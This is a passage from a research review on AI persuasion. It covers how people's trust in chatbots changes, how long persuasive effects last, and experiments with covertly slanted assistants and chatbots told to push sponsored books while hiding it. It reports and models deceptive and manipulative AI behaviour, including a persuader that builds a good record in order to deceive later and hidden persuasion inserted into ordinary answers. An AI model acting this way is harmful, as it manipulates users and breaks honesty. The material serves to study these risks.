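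The table shows how many of the students who had full conversations with the AI adopted its false answer in the fifth round.

| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Students who never saw the correct answers followed an AI that had been wrong four times in a row at least as often as one that had always been right. Students who saw the answers learned quickly, but about a fifth still let a consistently wrong AI persuade them to abandon something they knew.

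Learning that the AI was reliable also made some students easier to mislead. Of those who had seen it get four questions right, 67% accepted its false answer, compared with 38% of those who used the same AI but got no confirmation that it was right. The gap is large, though the percentages are rough because each group had only about 50 students.

In an earlier experiment, in which students were not given the answers, they rated a consistently wrong AI as making errors more often than a consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7). But they adopted the two AIs' final answers at nearly the same rate, 89% of the time for the wrong AI and 90% for the right one.

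This seems to conflict with the quiz, in which people became more resistant even though they learned the answers only at the end. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. Quiz takers on their own got 70% of the questions right, but the students got about half right, and the researchers deliberately included questions on which each student was confident and wrong. When the students disagreed with the AI, they therefore had little basis for judging who was mistaken. If this is the reason, people can use their own knowledge to learn that an AI is unreliable, but only on subjects they know well.

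Students' trust in the AI also began high and fell when it made visible errors. In the last experiment, participants agreed with GPT-5 in the final round 90% of the time after it had a perfect record and 55% of the time after it had been right in only half of the rounds. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to tell apart. Liu and colleagues had likewise found that people judged an AI more harshly than a person for an error they caught. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, and so see a machine's past performance as a better guide to its future performance. Human advisers may also have explained even correct answers too poorly to get credit for them.

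Even students who recognised that the AI was unreliable didn't know why. When it had been wrong every time and they had seen the answers, they thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes and that somebody had told it to mislead them. The reason matters for how they would use it next, because an AI that is bad at physics may still be a good source on history, while one told to deceive shouldn't be trusted on any subject.

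### Four weeks of conversation

Two studies followed people for four weeks. In the larger one, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults talked once a week with a chatbot about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation, keeping the same chatbot and topic throughout. They knew the chatbot was an AI. After each conversation they rated how strongly they still held their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. They also said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

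*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that most answers changed little from week to week, typically by about 10 points on the 100-point scale. People who began highly convinced of their arguments rarely became much less convinced. Yet many participants reported fairly large changes of opinion, and those who trusted language models more reported larger changes.

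These two results are hard to reconcile if we take both literally, since people whose views changed substantially every week should have become less attached to their initial arguments. Carrillo and colleagues interpret the reported change mainly as a feeling of having been influenced. People may find a chatbot's argument impressive and say it affected them, but keep their original beliefs.

We can't tell from the study whether the chatbots lost force, because it had no control group. The steady level of reported change could mean that the fourth conversation was as persuasive as the first, or that none of the conversations changed anyone's mind and people gave the same polite answer each time. A group that talked to a chatbot about something unrelated would have helped to separate these possibilities.

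The design has other gaps. Participants gave their first ratings after the first conversation, so the ratings can't show whether that conversation changed their minds. The chatbots also had no position to argue for. They were told to point out fallacies, keep replies to about 100 words and stay on topic, while the website encouraged participants to challenge the chatbots. Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered ended up in the final sample. People who grew bored with the chatbot or stopped trusting it were probably more likely to leave, which would make resistance look rarer than it was.

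The smaller study measured accuracy instead of opinions. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions two weeks apart. In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot tried to persuade people of the correct answer, and the researchers had removed the items it got wrong in testing.

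The AI's influence did not wear off. Discussing the items with the AI raised accuracy by 22 points in the first session, 15 in the second and 26 in the third. The share of participants' messages agreeing with the AI rose from 21% to 28.5%.

However, people got worse at spotting fakes on their own. After using the AI, they judged new items 15.3 points less accurately in the last session than in the first. The only clear decline was on fake items, while accuracy on real ones held steady. Even so, 27% of participants moved from doubting the AI to trusting it. One of them had complained that it cited no sources, but later credited it with teaching them to check several.

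Growing dependence would explain these results. People who have just had an expert assistant may put less effort into the next judgment, and participants had little reason to become suspicious of this AI. But the evidence that they lost any skill is weak. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before they used the AI, was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −15.3 to 1.7). That suggests they mostly recovered between sessions. Rani and colleagues also had no group that did the same task without AI, so boredom, tiredness or harder items could explain some of the decline. They found no sign of growing vigilance, but we can learn little from their results about how people respond to an AI that misleads them.

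### A model of learned trust

A simple model helps to explain why people might learn to resist some AI persuaders and not others. Suppose that a listener keeps an estimate of how often a source is right and updates it after each claim they can check:

estimated reliability = (4 + r) ÷ (5 + n)

Here n is the number of claims the listener has checked and r is the number that were right. The 4 and the 5 represent the listener's starting trust, as if they had already checked five claims and found four of them right, which gives an initial estimate of 80%. That figure is an assumption, but a high starting estimate fits how the students treated the AI at first.

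Suppose also that the listener, like the quiz takers, would be right 70% of the time alone, and follows the source as long as they estimate its reliability to be above 70%. The table compares a persuader that is wrong 50% of the time with one that is wrong 5% of the time, assuming each makes the number of errors expected from its error rate.

| Claims checked | Wrong half the time | Wrong one time in twenty |
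|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 67% | 87% |
| 20 | 56% | 92% |
| 40 | 53% | 93% |

After four checks, the listener stops following the persuader who is wrong half the time, because the estimate has fallen to (4 + 2) ÷ (5 + 4) = 67%. Trust in the more accurate persuader keeps growing, and after 20 checks with one error the estimate is (4 + 19) ÷ (5 + 20) = 92%. An error on the first check would lower the estimate to 67%, but one correct claim would bring it back above 70%.

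The listener has good reason to trust the second persuader, since a source that is right 95% of the time is a much better guide than their own judgment. But they trust the one false claim as much as the nineteen true ones. That may do little harm if the errors are random, but a persuader that can choose which claim to falsify can choose the one that decides a vote or a large purchase.

The table also assumes that the listener can check every claim. If they can check only one in ten, they will catch the less accurate persuader in an error about once in 20 claims and the more accurate one about once in 200. The chance of hearing 40 claims without catching an error is 13% with the less accurate persuader (0.95⁴⁰) and 82% with the more accurate one (0.995⁴⁰). The listener would never catch a persuader that lied only about things they couldn't check.

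A long history makes trust slower to change. Suppose a listener has checked 200 of a chatbot's claims and found 160 (80%) of them right. If the chatbot is then wrong half the time, the listener will need more than 100 further checks before their estimate of its accuracy falls below 70%. This may not be realistic, since people could notice a sudden change and disregard the older record. But it suggests that a familiar assistant could mislead people for longer than a new one.

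*A Theory of Credibility* (1985), by the economist Joel Sobel, models a persuader who plans ahead. A listener makes a series of decisions using information from an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. After each decision, the listener finds out whether the information was true. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy wants the listener to choose badly, but a single exposed lie would end its influence. It therefore has a reason to give honest, useful advice when little is at stake and save the lie for a decision important enough to be worth losing the listener's trust.

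Sobel's model goes further than the simple model, which treats reliability as a fixed trait. An enemy may also build a good record in order to mislead later, so the record alone can't prove that the adviser is a friend. The students who saw an AI get four answers right and then believed its false fifth answer were in a similar position, except that the researchers had chosen when the AI would mislead them.

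Sobel's enemy also loses its influence once the listener catches it, because the listener then knows whom to ignore. An AI persuader could avoid this, since a sender whose chatbot has lost people's trust can introduce another with a new name and no record. Listeners could respond by keeping one estimate of reliability for all AIs, but then the many accurate ones would hide the few that mislead. Suppose 2% of the AI claims someone reads come from persuaders that are wrong half the time, and the rest are wrong 5% of the time. Then 5.9% of all the claims are wrong, compared with 5% without the bad persuaders, which is too small a difference for readers to notice.

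Checking claims also does not protect listeners from a persuader that misleads by leaving things out. A chatbot that mentions only the benefits of a policy may pass every check, and the listener will then consider it more reliable.

### What a clean test would need

None of these studies shows whether experience with AI persuasion protects people against the next AI persuader. A better experiment would assign prior exposure at random, because people who happen to have met more AI persuasion differ from others in too many ways, such as how much they already trust AI. For example, one group could have 20 conversations with AI persuaders over two months, while another had 20 conversations with the same AI about recipes or travel. The second group would let researchers separate the effect of being persuaded from the effect of getting used to chatbots. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has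 little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that assigned repeated persuasion at random, but the persuasion was hidden from participants.

At the end, everyone would talk to a new AI. Within each group, some people would discuss a new topic with an AI that tried to persuade them, and others would have an unrelated conversation. The difference in their opinions on the topic would measure the AI's persuasive effect, which the experiment would compare between the experienced and inexperienced groups. The final conversation should happen some weeks after the exposure ends, to test whether any learned discounting lasts. Everyone should then give their opinions equally soon after that conversation, because persuasive effects fade over time anyway, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when they contacted their participants again.

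The chatbot has to argue equally well with both groups. If it argued worse after a long session, people would look more resistant than they are, so it should start the final conversation with an empty memory. Researchers could also have judges rate the arguments without knowing which group each conversation came from.

Some participants in each group should know that the final persuader is an AI, and others should believe it is a person. A further group should meet the original AI again, some of them with its style changed. The pattern of results would then help to identify what people had learned:

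| Where experienced people are harder to persuade | Most likely reason |
|---|---|
| With the original AI, only in its old style | Habituation to that style |
| With the original AI in any style, but not a new AI | Distrust of that particular AI |
| With a new AI, only when they know it is one | Discounting of AI as a source |
| With a new AI, whether or not they know | Better judgment of arguments, or wariness of everyone |

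To distinguish better judgment from general wariness, the final persuader should argue for true claims with some participants and false claims with others. Participants who had become better judges would resist mainly the false claims. The experiment should also vary whether participants learn which earlier claims were false, because that made a large difference to Jones and colleagues' students.

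People who dislike the conversations will tend to drop out, and they may be the ones who learned to resist. Researchers should therefore try to test everyone they assigned, including those who stopped early. If they tested only those who finished, as the Italian study did, they might conclude that nobody had learned to resist.

Such an experiment would have to be large because it compares two effects. Suppose the AI normally moves opinions by 10 points and people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that experience halves the effect, researchers would need about 500 people in each of four groups (experienced and inexperienced people, with and without a persuader at the end). To detect a drop from 10 points to 8, they would need about 3,100 in each group, or more than 12,000 in total, before adding any of the other comparisons.

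## How much of a conversation's effect remains after weeks and months

People forget arguments, hear the other side and drift back towards what they thought before. An AI's influence on them therefore shrinks even if they never learn to distrust it.

Forgetting and learned distrust can both return people to their old opinion, so researchers can't distinguish them with a follow-up survey. Comparing AI with human persuaders can help. If AI's effect faded mainly because people came to distrust AI, the effect of talking to a person should last longer.

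### Experts against AI

Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison over a longer period than any earlier follow-up of AI conversations. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policies, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

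The researchers gave the human persuaders considerable help. They picked the best lay persuaders through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Most later returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

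| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies of older models and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. The newer systems seem to have been more persuasive because they wrote more and faster, producing about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

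In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people, about two thirds, rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. In the conversations this survey covered, AI had originally moved opinions by 12.9 points and human persuaders by 7.3. AI's effect was now 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9), too small to distinguish from zero.

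By these estimates, AI kept 14% of its immediate effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, but the uncertainty is large. If we treat the immediate effects as exact, the intervals run from 3% to 26% for AI and from 0% to 26% for the humans. There is therefore no sign that AI's influence fades faster, but we can't conclude that it lasts longer. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect faster fading, because opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to be less stable, and long, rapid replies may leave little time for scrutiny.

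The researchers never told participants whether their partner was an AI, though some probably guessed, since a person can't type 300 words in a second. Without a label to react to, it is even less likely that distrust of AI caused the fading. It also means the result can't show whether AI persuasion fades faster when people know its source.

The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments, which left less room to pick a convenient analysis. The choice of analysis matters most for the 1.9 points that AI retained, because the lower end of that interval is close to zero. The large decline would appear under almost any reasonable analysis.

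People may overstate how far they have moved just after a pleasant conversation, so some of the decline may be that exaggeration disappearing by the next survey rather than forgetting. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as politeness. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the other 11, some of which may never have been a real change of mind.

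In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, people talked to an AI or a canvasser and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants made the same choice with another £1, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so up to about a third of the lead could have remained. The second gift was also a new decision, and some people who had given the first time may have felt they had done their share.

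### Shorter follow-ups

An earlier project by some of the same researchers, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and contacted some of them again a month later. Over that month, GPT-4o's effect on opinions fell from 8.80 points to 3.17 in one set of conversations and from 8.99 to 3.75 in another.

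Other participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message's effect was 6.05 points at first and 3.00 points a month later. The conversation's effect was nearly 3 points larger at first, but almost all of that difference was gone after a month. If this is typical, a campaign gains most from conversation shortly before people vote or buy.

These results also suggest that the effect on opinions fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards. In the 2025 study, about 39% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by the same proportion every month, less than 0.01% would remain after ten months, but in the 2026 study 14% of AI's effect still remained by then. The studies used different models and policies, so the comparison is rough, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Part of a conversation's effect seems to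 last much longer than the rest.

The best-known figure for elections is less certain than it seems. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. They knew it was an AI, but the researchers told them it was neutral. Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris one, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, reported that roughly a third of the effect persisted a month later.

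That third comes from relating each person's change right after the conversation to their change at the follow-up. For each point that people had moved at first, they were on average still 0.34 points from their starting position. But this number could be above zero even if the conversation had no lasting effect. Suppose a woman's real opinion of Harris is 60, but she carelessly enters 55 at the start. She will probably answer closer to 60 both after the conversation and a month later, which would look like a lasting change of opinion. Lin and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but this only partly solves the problem when those answers are inaccurate.

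The more direct method compares people who talked to the Harris chatbot with those who talked to the Trump one. In that comparison, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, but this remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues point out that a smaller effect in a smaller sample is hard to detect. The data are therefore compatible with either a third of the effect surviving or none of it.

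In other studies the effect hardly faded. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction was just as large two months later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people for two weeks after a conversation meant to make them more aware that they might be wrong. The effect was the same size after two weeks, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a decline of nearly half. In a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations was still measurable after three weeks.

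Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report an effect that grew over two weeks in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for a milder view of the acts each person had rated harshly and a stricter view of those they had rated mildly. When it argued for leniency, average ratings on a nine-point scale fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and to 6.81 two weeks later.

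However, ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms also fell slightly over those two weeks. With that drift subtracted, the chatbot's effect was 0.47 points both immediately and at the follow-up. The effect did increase somewhat for the smaller number of acts where the chatbot argued for strictness, but that result is based on only 26 people. The chatbot's overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts had disappeared after two weeks.

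Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, because other research has found that conformity to a group fades within about three days. But people who conform usually learn only what others think, whereas participants in Teng's study heard arguments. A fair comparison would have a person make the same arguments as the AI. The study of experts against AI did this, and the human effect did not fade significantly faster.

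The table gives each effect on the study's own scale, so only the last column allows comparisons between rows.

| Subject | Study | Interval | At first | At follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements (towards leniency) | Teng and colleagues | 2 weeks | 0.47 | 0.47 | 100% |
| Intellectual humility | *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable* | 2 weeks | 0.187 | 0.187 | 100% |
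| British policies, conversation | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 8.80 and 8.99 | 3.17 and 3.75 | 36% and 42% |
| British policies, written message | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |
| US presidential candidates | Lin and colleagues | over 1 month | about 2 to 4 | not detectable | 26% or 34%, depending on method |
| Conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 2 months | about a fifth of the belief | about the same | about 100% |
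| Donations, AI | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4.5 months | 21.3 | not detectable | unknown |
| British policies, AI | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| British policies, human persuaders | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The subject seems to matter at least as much as the time elapsed. The effect on belief in conspiracy theories held steady for two months, while the effect on support for policies fell by more than half in one, so a retention rate from one subject is a poor guide to another. Perhaps people keep hearing the other side of a live political argument but hear no further arguments about a hypothetical case involving a manager's relative. They may also remember the rating they gave two weeks earlier and repeat it.

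### What repeated conversations could add

A sender can make up for forgetting by coming back. Suppose that each conversation moves a person by e points, and that a share r of whatever they have gained survives until the next conversation. Just after the second conversation the total is e + er, after the third it is e + er + er², and after many it approaches:

total = e / (1 − r)

In the 2026 study, the effect e was 12.9 points, of which 1.9 points remained after about ten months (43 weeks), a fraction of 1.9 ÷ 12.9 = 0.147. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every week, the weekly survival rate would be 0.147^(1/43) = 0.9564. One conversation a week would then eventually move the average person by 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9564) = 296 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

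People might also respond less to each new conversation, through either habituation or discounting. If each conversation has only d times the effect of the one before, the total just after the nth is:

total = e(rⁿ − dⁿ) / (r − d)

The next table uses the same e and r, with one conversation a week. In the first column of results, every conversation works as well as the first. Each conversation is 10% weaker than the one before it in the second column, and 50% weaker in the third.

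| Conversations | No weakening | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 48 | 41 | 22 |
| 14 | 137 | 70 | 15 |
| 52 | 267 | 22 | 3 |

If conversations don't lose force, the total keeps climbing towards 296. If they do, it peaks and then falls, because new conversations add too little to replace what people forget. The peak comes after 14 weeks with d = 0.9 and after four with d = 0.5. Even a slow loss of force would therefore matter a great deal over a year. But nobody has measured d for political conversations, and the decline in the quiz experiment, over ten questions in half an hour, is a poor substitute.

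A shift of 70 points is hardly more believable than one of 296, so something other than the missing d must be wrong with these calculations. One error is assuming a constant rate of forgetting. The ten-month figure implies that 83% of an effect survives each month, so monthly conversations would add up to 74 points. The 2025 study directly measured how much of the effect survived after one month and found about 39%. At that rate, monthly conversations would add up to only 21 points. The first few weeks of forgetting matter most to a frequent sender, and a survey after ten months provides very little information about them.

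The ten-month figure may understate the effect in the distant future. If the last 1.9 points of each conversation's effect never faded, they would accumulate. With d = 0.9, the total would settle near 1.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 19 points instead of falling towards zero.

The formulas also leave out the scale's upper limit. Someone who starts at 95 can't move by 12.9 points, and people close to the top probably move less. In the 2026 study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial support for the policy and 3.7 among those with fairly high support. We can add a ceiling by assuming that each conversation closes a fixed share of the distance to 100. For a person who starts at 50, 12.9 points is about 26% of that distance. Weekly conversations without any weakening would then take this person to about 94. That fits on the scale, but a campaign that brought the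 average undecided person to 94 would be unprecedented, so the missing ceiling can't be the formulas' only problem.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that effects simply add up across conversations. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, and there are only so many things to say about one policy, so a second conversation will mostly repeat the first. The people who were easiest to persuade will already have shifted their views, and opponents can hold conversations of their own. The small effect in the eight-week field experiment, despite repeated attempts at persuasion, is another reason for doubt.

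Repeated conversations could still have a larger effect than these objections suggest. A second conversation might remind people of arguments they had half forgotten and help them remember those arguments for longer. It would then raise r even if it added little to e. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or compound it. Researchers could test this by giving people the same number of conversations at different intervals and surveying them again months after the last one.

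## Covert, personalised and conversational AI in daily use

When a chatbot adds an argument to its answer, users can't skip it as they skip banner ads. The argument appears within text they asked for, in the same typeface and tone, and the model words it differently each time.

People also lose more by ignoring an assistant, because they give up its help with recipes and tax forms. If one answer in thirty contains a hidden argument, they would have to give up 29 honest answers to avoid the slanted one.

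Users could still, in principle, habituate to such an assistant or learn to discount what it says. If it keeps bringing up the same policy, even in different words, a user might tire of the subject or work out why it keeps coming up. Researchers have to watch people use one for weeks to find out whether this happens.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company trying to influence its users would presumably be subtler. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla (2026) tested how much that subtler approach could achieve.

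Researchers emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up for a chatbot platform they had built to resemble ChatGPT. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option, and could search the web, speak aloud and import users' preferences from their existing assistant. For four weeks, participants earned money by using it for tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

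In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The assistant was told to wait until a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, money or taxes, then make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, the 632 people in one of these groups also each had one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view.

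The participants knew they were using an AI, but the researchers hid its aim. The consent form mentioned that they might come across persuasive information, so they may have been a little more alert than ordinary users.

The slanted assistant shifted opinions towards its side by 0.034 standard deviations (SD; 95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot proposal. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and one open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

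### Few openings and short mentions

Velez and colleagues had expected the assistant to mention basic income to nearly everyone in the first group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's news digest and put suggested topics about money on the home page, which helped raise the figure to 60% by the end.

Even that overstates how much persuasion took place, because it counts any mention of basic income. Only 44% of the group heard an argument for the side the assistant was supposed to take. When the assistant had to argue against basic income, it often began by acknowledging its benefits. Each person averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations in eight weeks.

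Most political topics would have come up in fewer conversations. Economic problems accounted for 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The researchers also cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote.

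A rough calculation suggests that this scarcity explains only part of the tenfold gap. Among people who answered the final survey, having the slanted assistant raised the chance of hearing an argument for its side by 51 percentage points. If hearing one had moved people as much as the open conversation did, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, about half the open conversation's effect. The observed effect was about a fifth of 0.18 SD, so scarcity leaves a roughly fivefold difference unexplained.

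The mentions were also short. In a typical conversation where the assistant raised basic income, the sentences that named it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. If persuasion were proportional to word count, the expected effect would fall from 0.18 SD to about 0.05, close to what the researchers found. Brevity may explain less than this calculation suggests, because persuasion probably isn't proportional to length. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and others, a 200-word message by GPT-4o had about two thirds of the immediate effect of a whole conversation.

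Forgetting is another possible explanation. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the hidden mentions were weeks old by the final survey. The slanted assistant's effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had given it an opening in the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 SD when the researchers extended the window to seven days. It looks as if the effect faded, although people who happened to discuss money the day before the survey may differ from those who didn't.

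A side experiment suggests that the hidden aim wasn't the obstacle. Before the main study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media's effects on mental health with the assistant, which defended those effects to some participants and gave others a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 SD, even though users didn't know about its instructions. The difference shrank to between 0.06 and 0.08 SD five to eight weeks after the first survey, and to 0.03 SD by the final survey, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. A familiar assistant can evidently persuade people covertly when they discuss the subject at some length.

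### What users noticed

People rated the slanted assistant slightly higher for trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and for seeming biased (by 0.12 SD). The open conversation raised the same ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 SD. The hidden approach therefore aroused about 90% less suspicion than the open conversation, but it was also about 90% less persuasive.

Users of the slanted assistant were also less willing to recommend the platform or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD each. Yet they trusted it as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. The number of messages is weak evidence of loyalty, since participants earned $4 for every week with at least ten conversations. Without that payment, some might have left. Leaving would protect them from this assistant, but they would be avoiding its messages rather than discounting them, and it wouldn't help them much if the next assistant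 were slanted too.

The experiment included weekly surveys, but they could not show whether the assistant's influence declined, because they detected no clear effect in the first place. The weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no upward or downward trend. If the effect had started at 0.034 SD and then halved, the drop would have been smaller than the standard error of any single weekly estimate. More than half of the group also had no chance to habituate to arguments for the assigned side, because they never heard one.

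The comparison between people who heard more and fewer arguments has the same problem. Velez and colleagues used each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would offer. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but the assistant did not move them any further. This could mean that a second argument adds nothing to the first. But if every conversation added the same small amount, the extra one would have added only about 0.03 SD, too little to detect by comparing thirds of the sample.

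Only people who had used the ordinary assistant went on to the open conversation about basic income. If half of those who had used the slanted assistant had done so too, the researchers could have checked whether eight weeks of hidden arguments had made people harder to persuade.

### Sponsored recommendations

Chances to persuade are more common in shopping, because people who ask a chatbot what to buy are asking it to influence their choice. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which labelling the sponsored books made little difference, also included groups that received no warning. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The researchers instructed two other versions of the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, and instructed one of these to hide the promotion.

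| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | about 12% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | about 10% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

Random choices would have given 20%. Conversation by itself made little difference. The large increase came only when the chatbot had instructions to persuade.

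The two approximate figures in the last column are calculated from other results that the researchers report. In the search group, for instance, the average score for identifying sponsored books was 2.9% when people who noticed no bias counted as zero, and 24.4% among those who did notice. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that about 12% of the group noticed bias. The concealed persuasion in the bottom row, at 14.6%, therefore aroused barely more suspicion than an ordinary list of search results, but it still had half the influence of the open version, measured from the 20% expected by chance.

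The chatbots relied heavily on wording to promote sponsored books. They wrote more about those books, described the others flatly and attached small warnings to them. Customers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot had talked down the alternatives, but the researchers didn't vary these tactics at random, so they can't be sure which ones caused the choice. A customer who reads that a novel "may feel slow" can't know that the chatbot would have praised its pace if the book had been sponsored. Customers see only a plausible description, so they have nothing to habituate to.

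Experience may not teach people to discount covert AI persuasion. They trust a source less when they catch it in an error, but someone steered towards a sponsored book may enjoy it and notice nothing wrong. Few participants changed their minds even when Salvi and colleagues revealed the manipulation. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and about a third kept the book. After the disclosure, that share fell by around 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, compared with 1.2 points in the search group.

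Each participant shopped only once in this experiment. The researchers say that repeated use could build either trust or scepticism, and that detection may improve as consumers hear more about AI persuasion. Most participants had nothing to learn from the experience because they thought they had received ordinary advice.

### Getting used to being known

An assistant that remembers its user might be more persuasive, or it might put the user on guard. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot had a summary of each person's answers to a long questionnaire; for another, it had summaries of their earlier conversations; and for the rest, it started afresh each day.

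After the first session, people with either personalised version said they were less likely to follow the advice than people with the non-personalised version, by 0.35 SD in the memory group and 0.41 SD in the questionnaire group. The memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so its instructions to be personal may have put people off by changing how it wrote. Over the following days, people in all three groups became more willing to follow the advice, and the questionnaire group partly caught up with the others.

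Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI feels intrusive when it seems to know someone too soon, and that this reaction weakens with repeated contact. If so, habituation does not always protect audiences, because it can reduce their suspicion of an AI as well as its power to persuade them.

Participants in all groups also found the chatbot more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it. By the end, they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking a friend or an expert. But everyone discussed a different topic each day, and no group spent the week without a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of the topics. The chatbot also gave ordinary advice and didn't argue for a position, so participants' growing receptiveness is only indirect evidence about persuasion.

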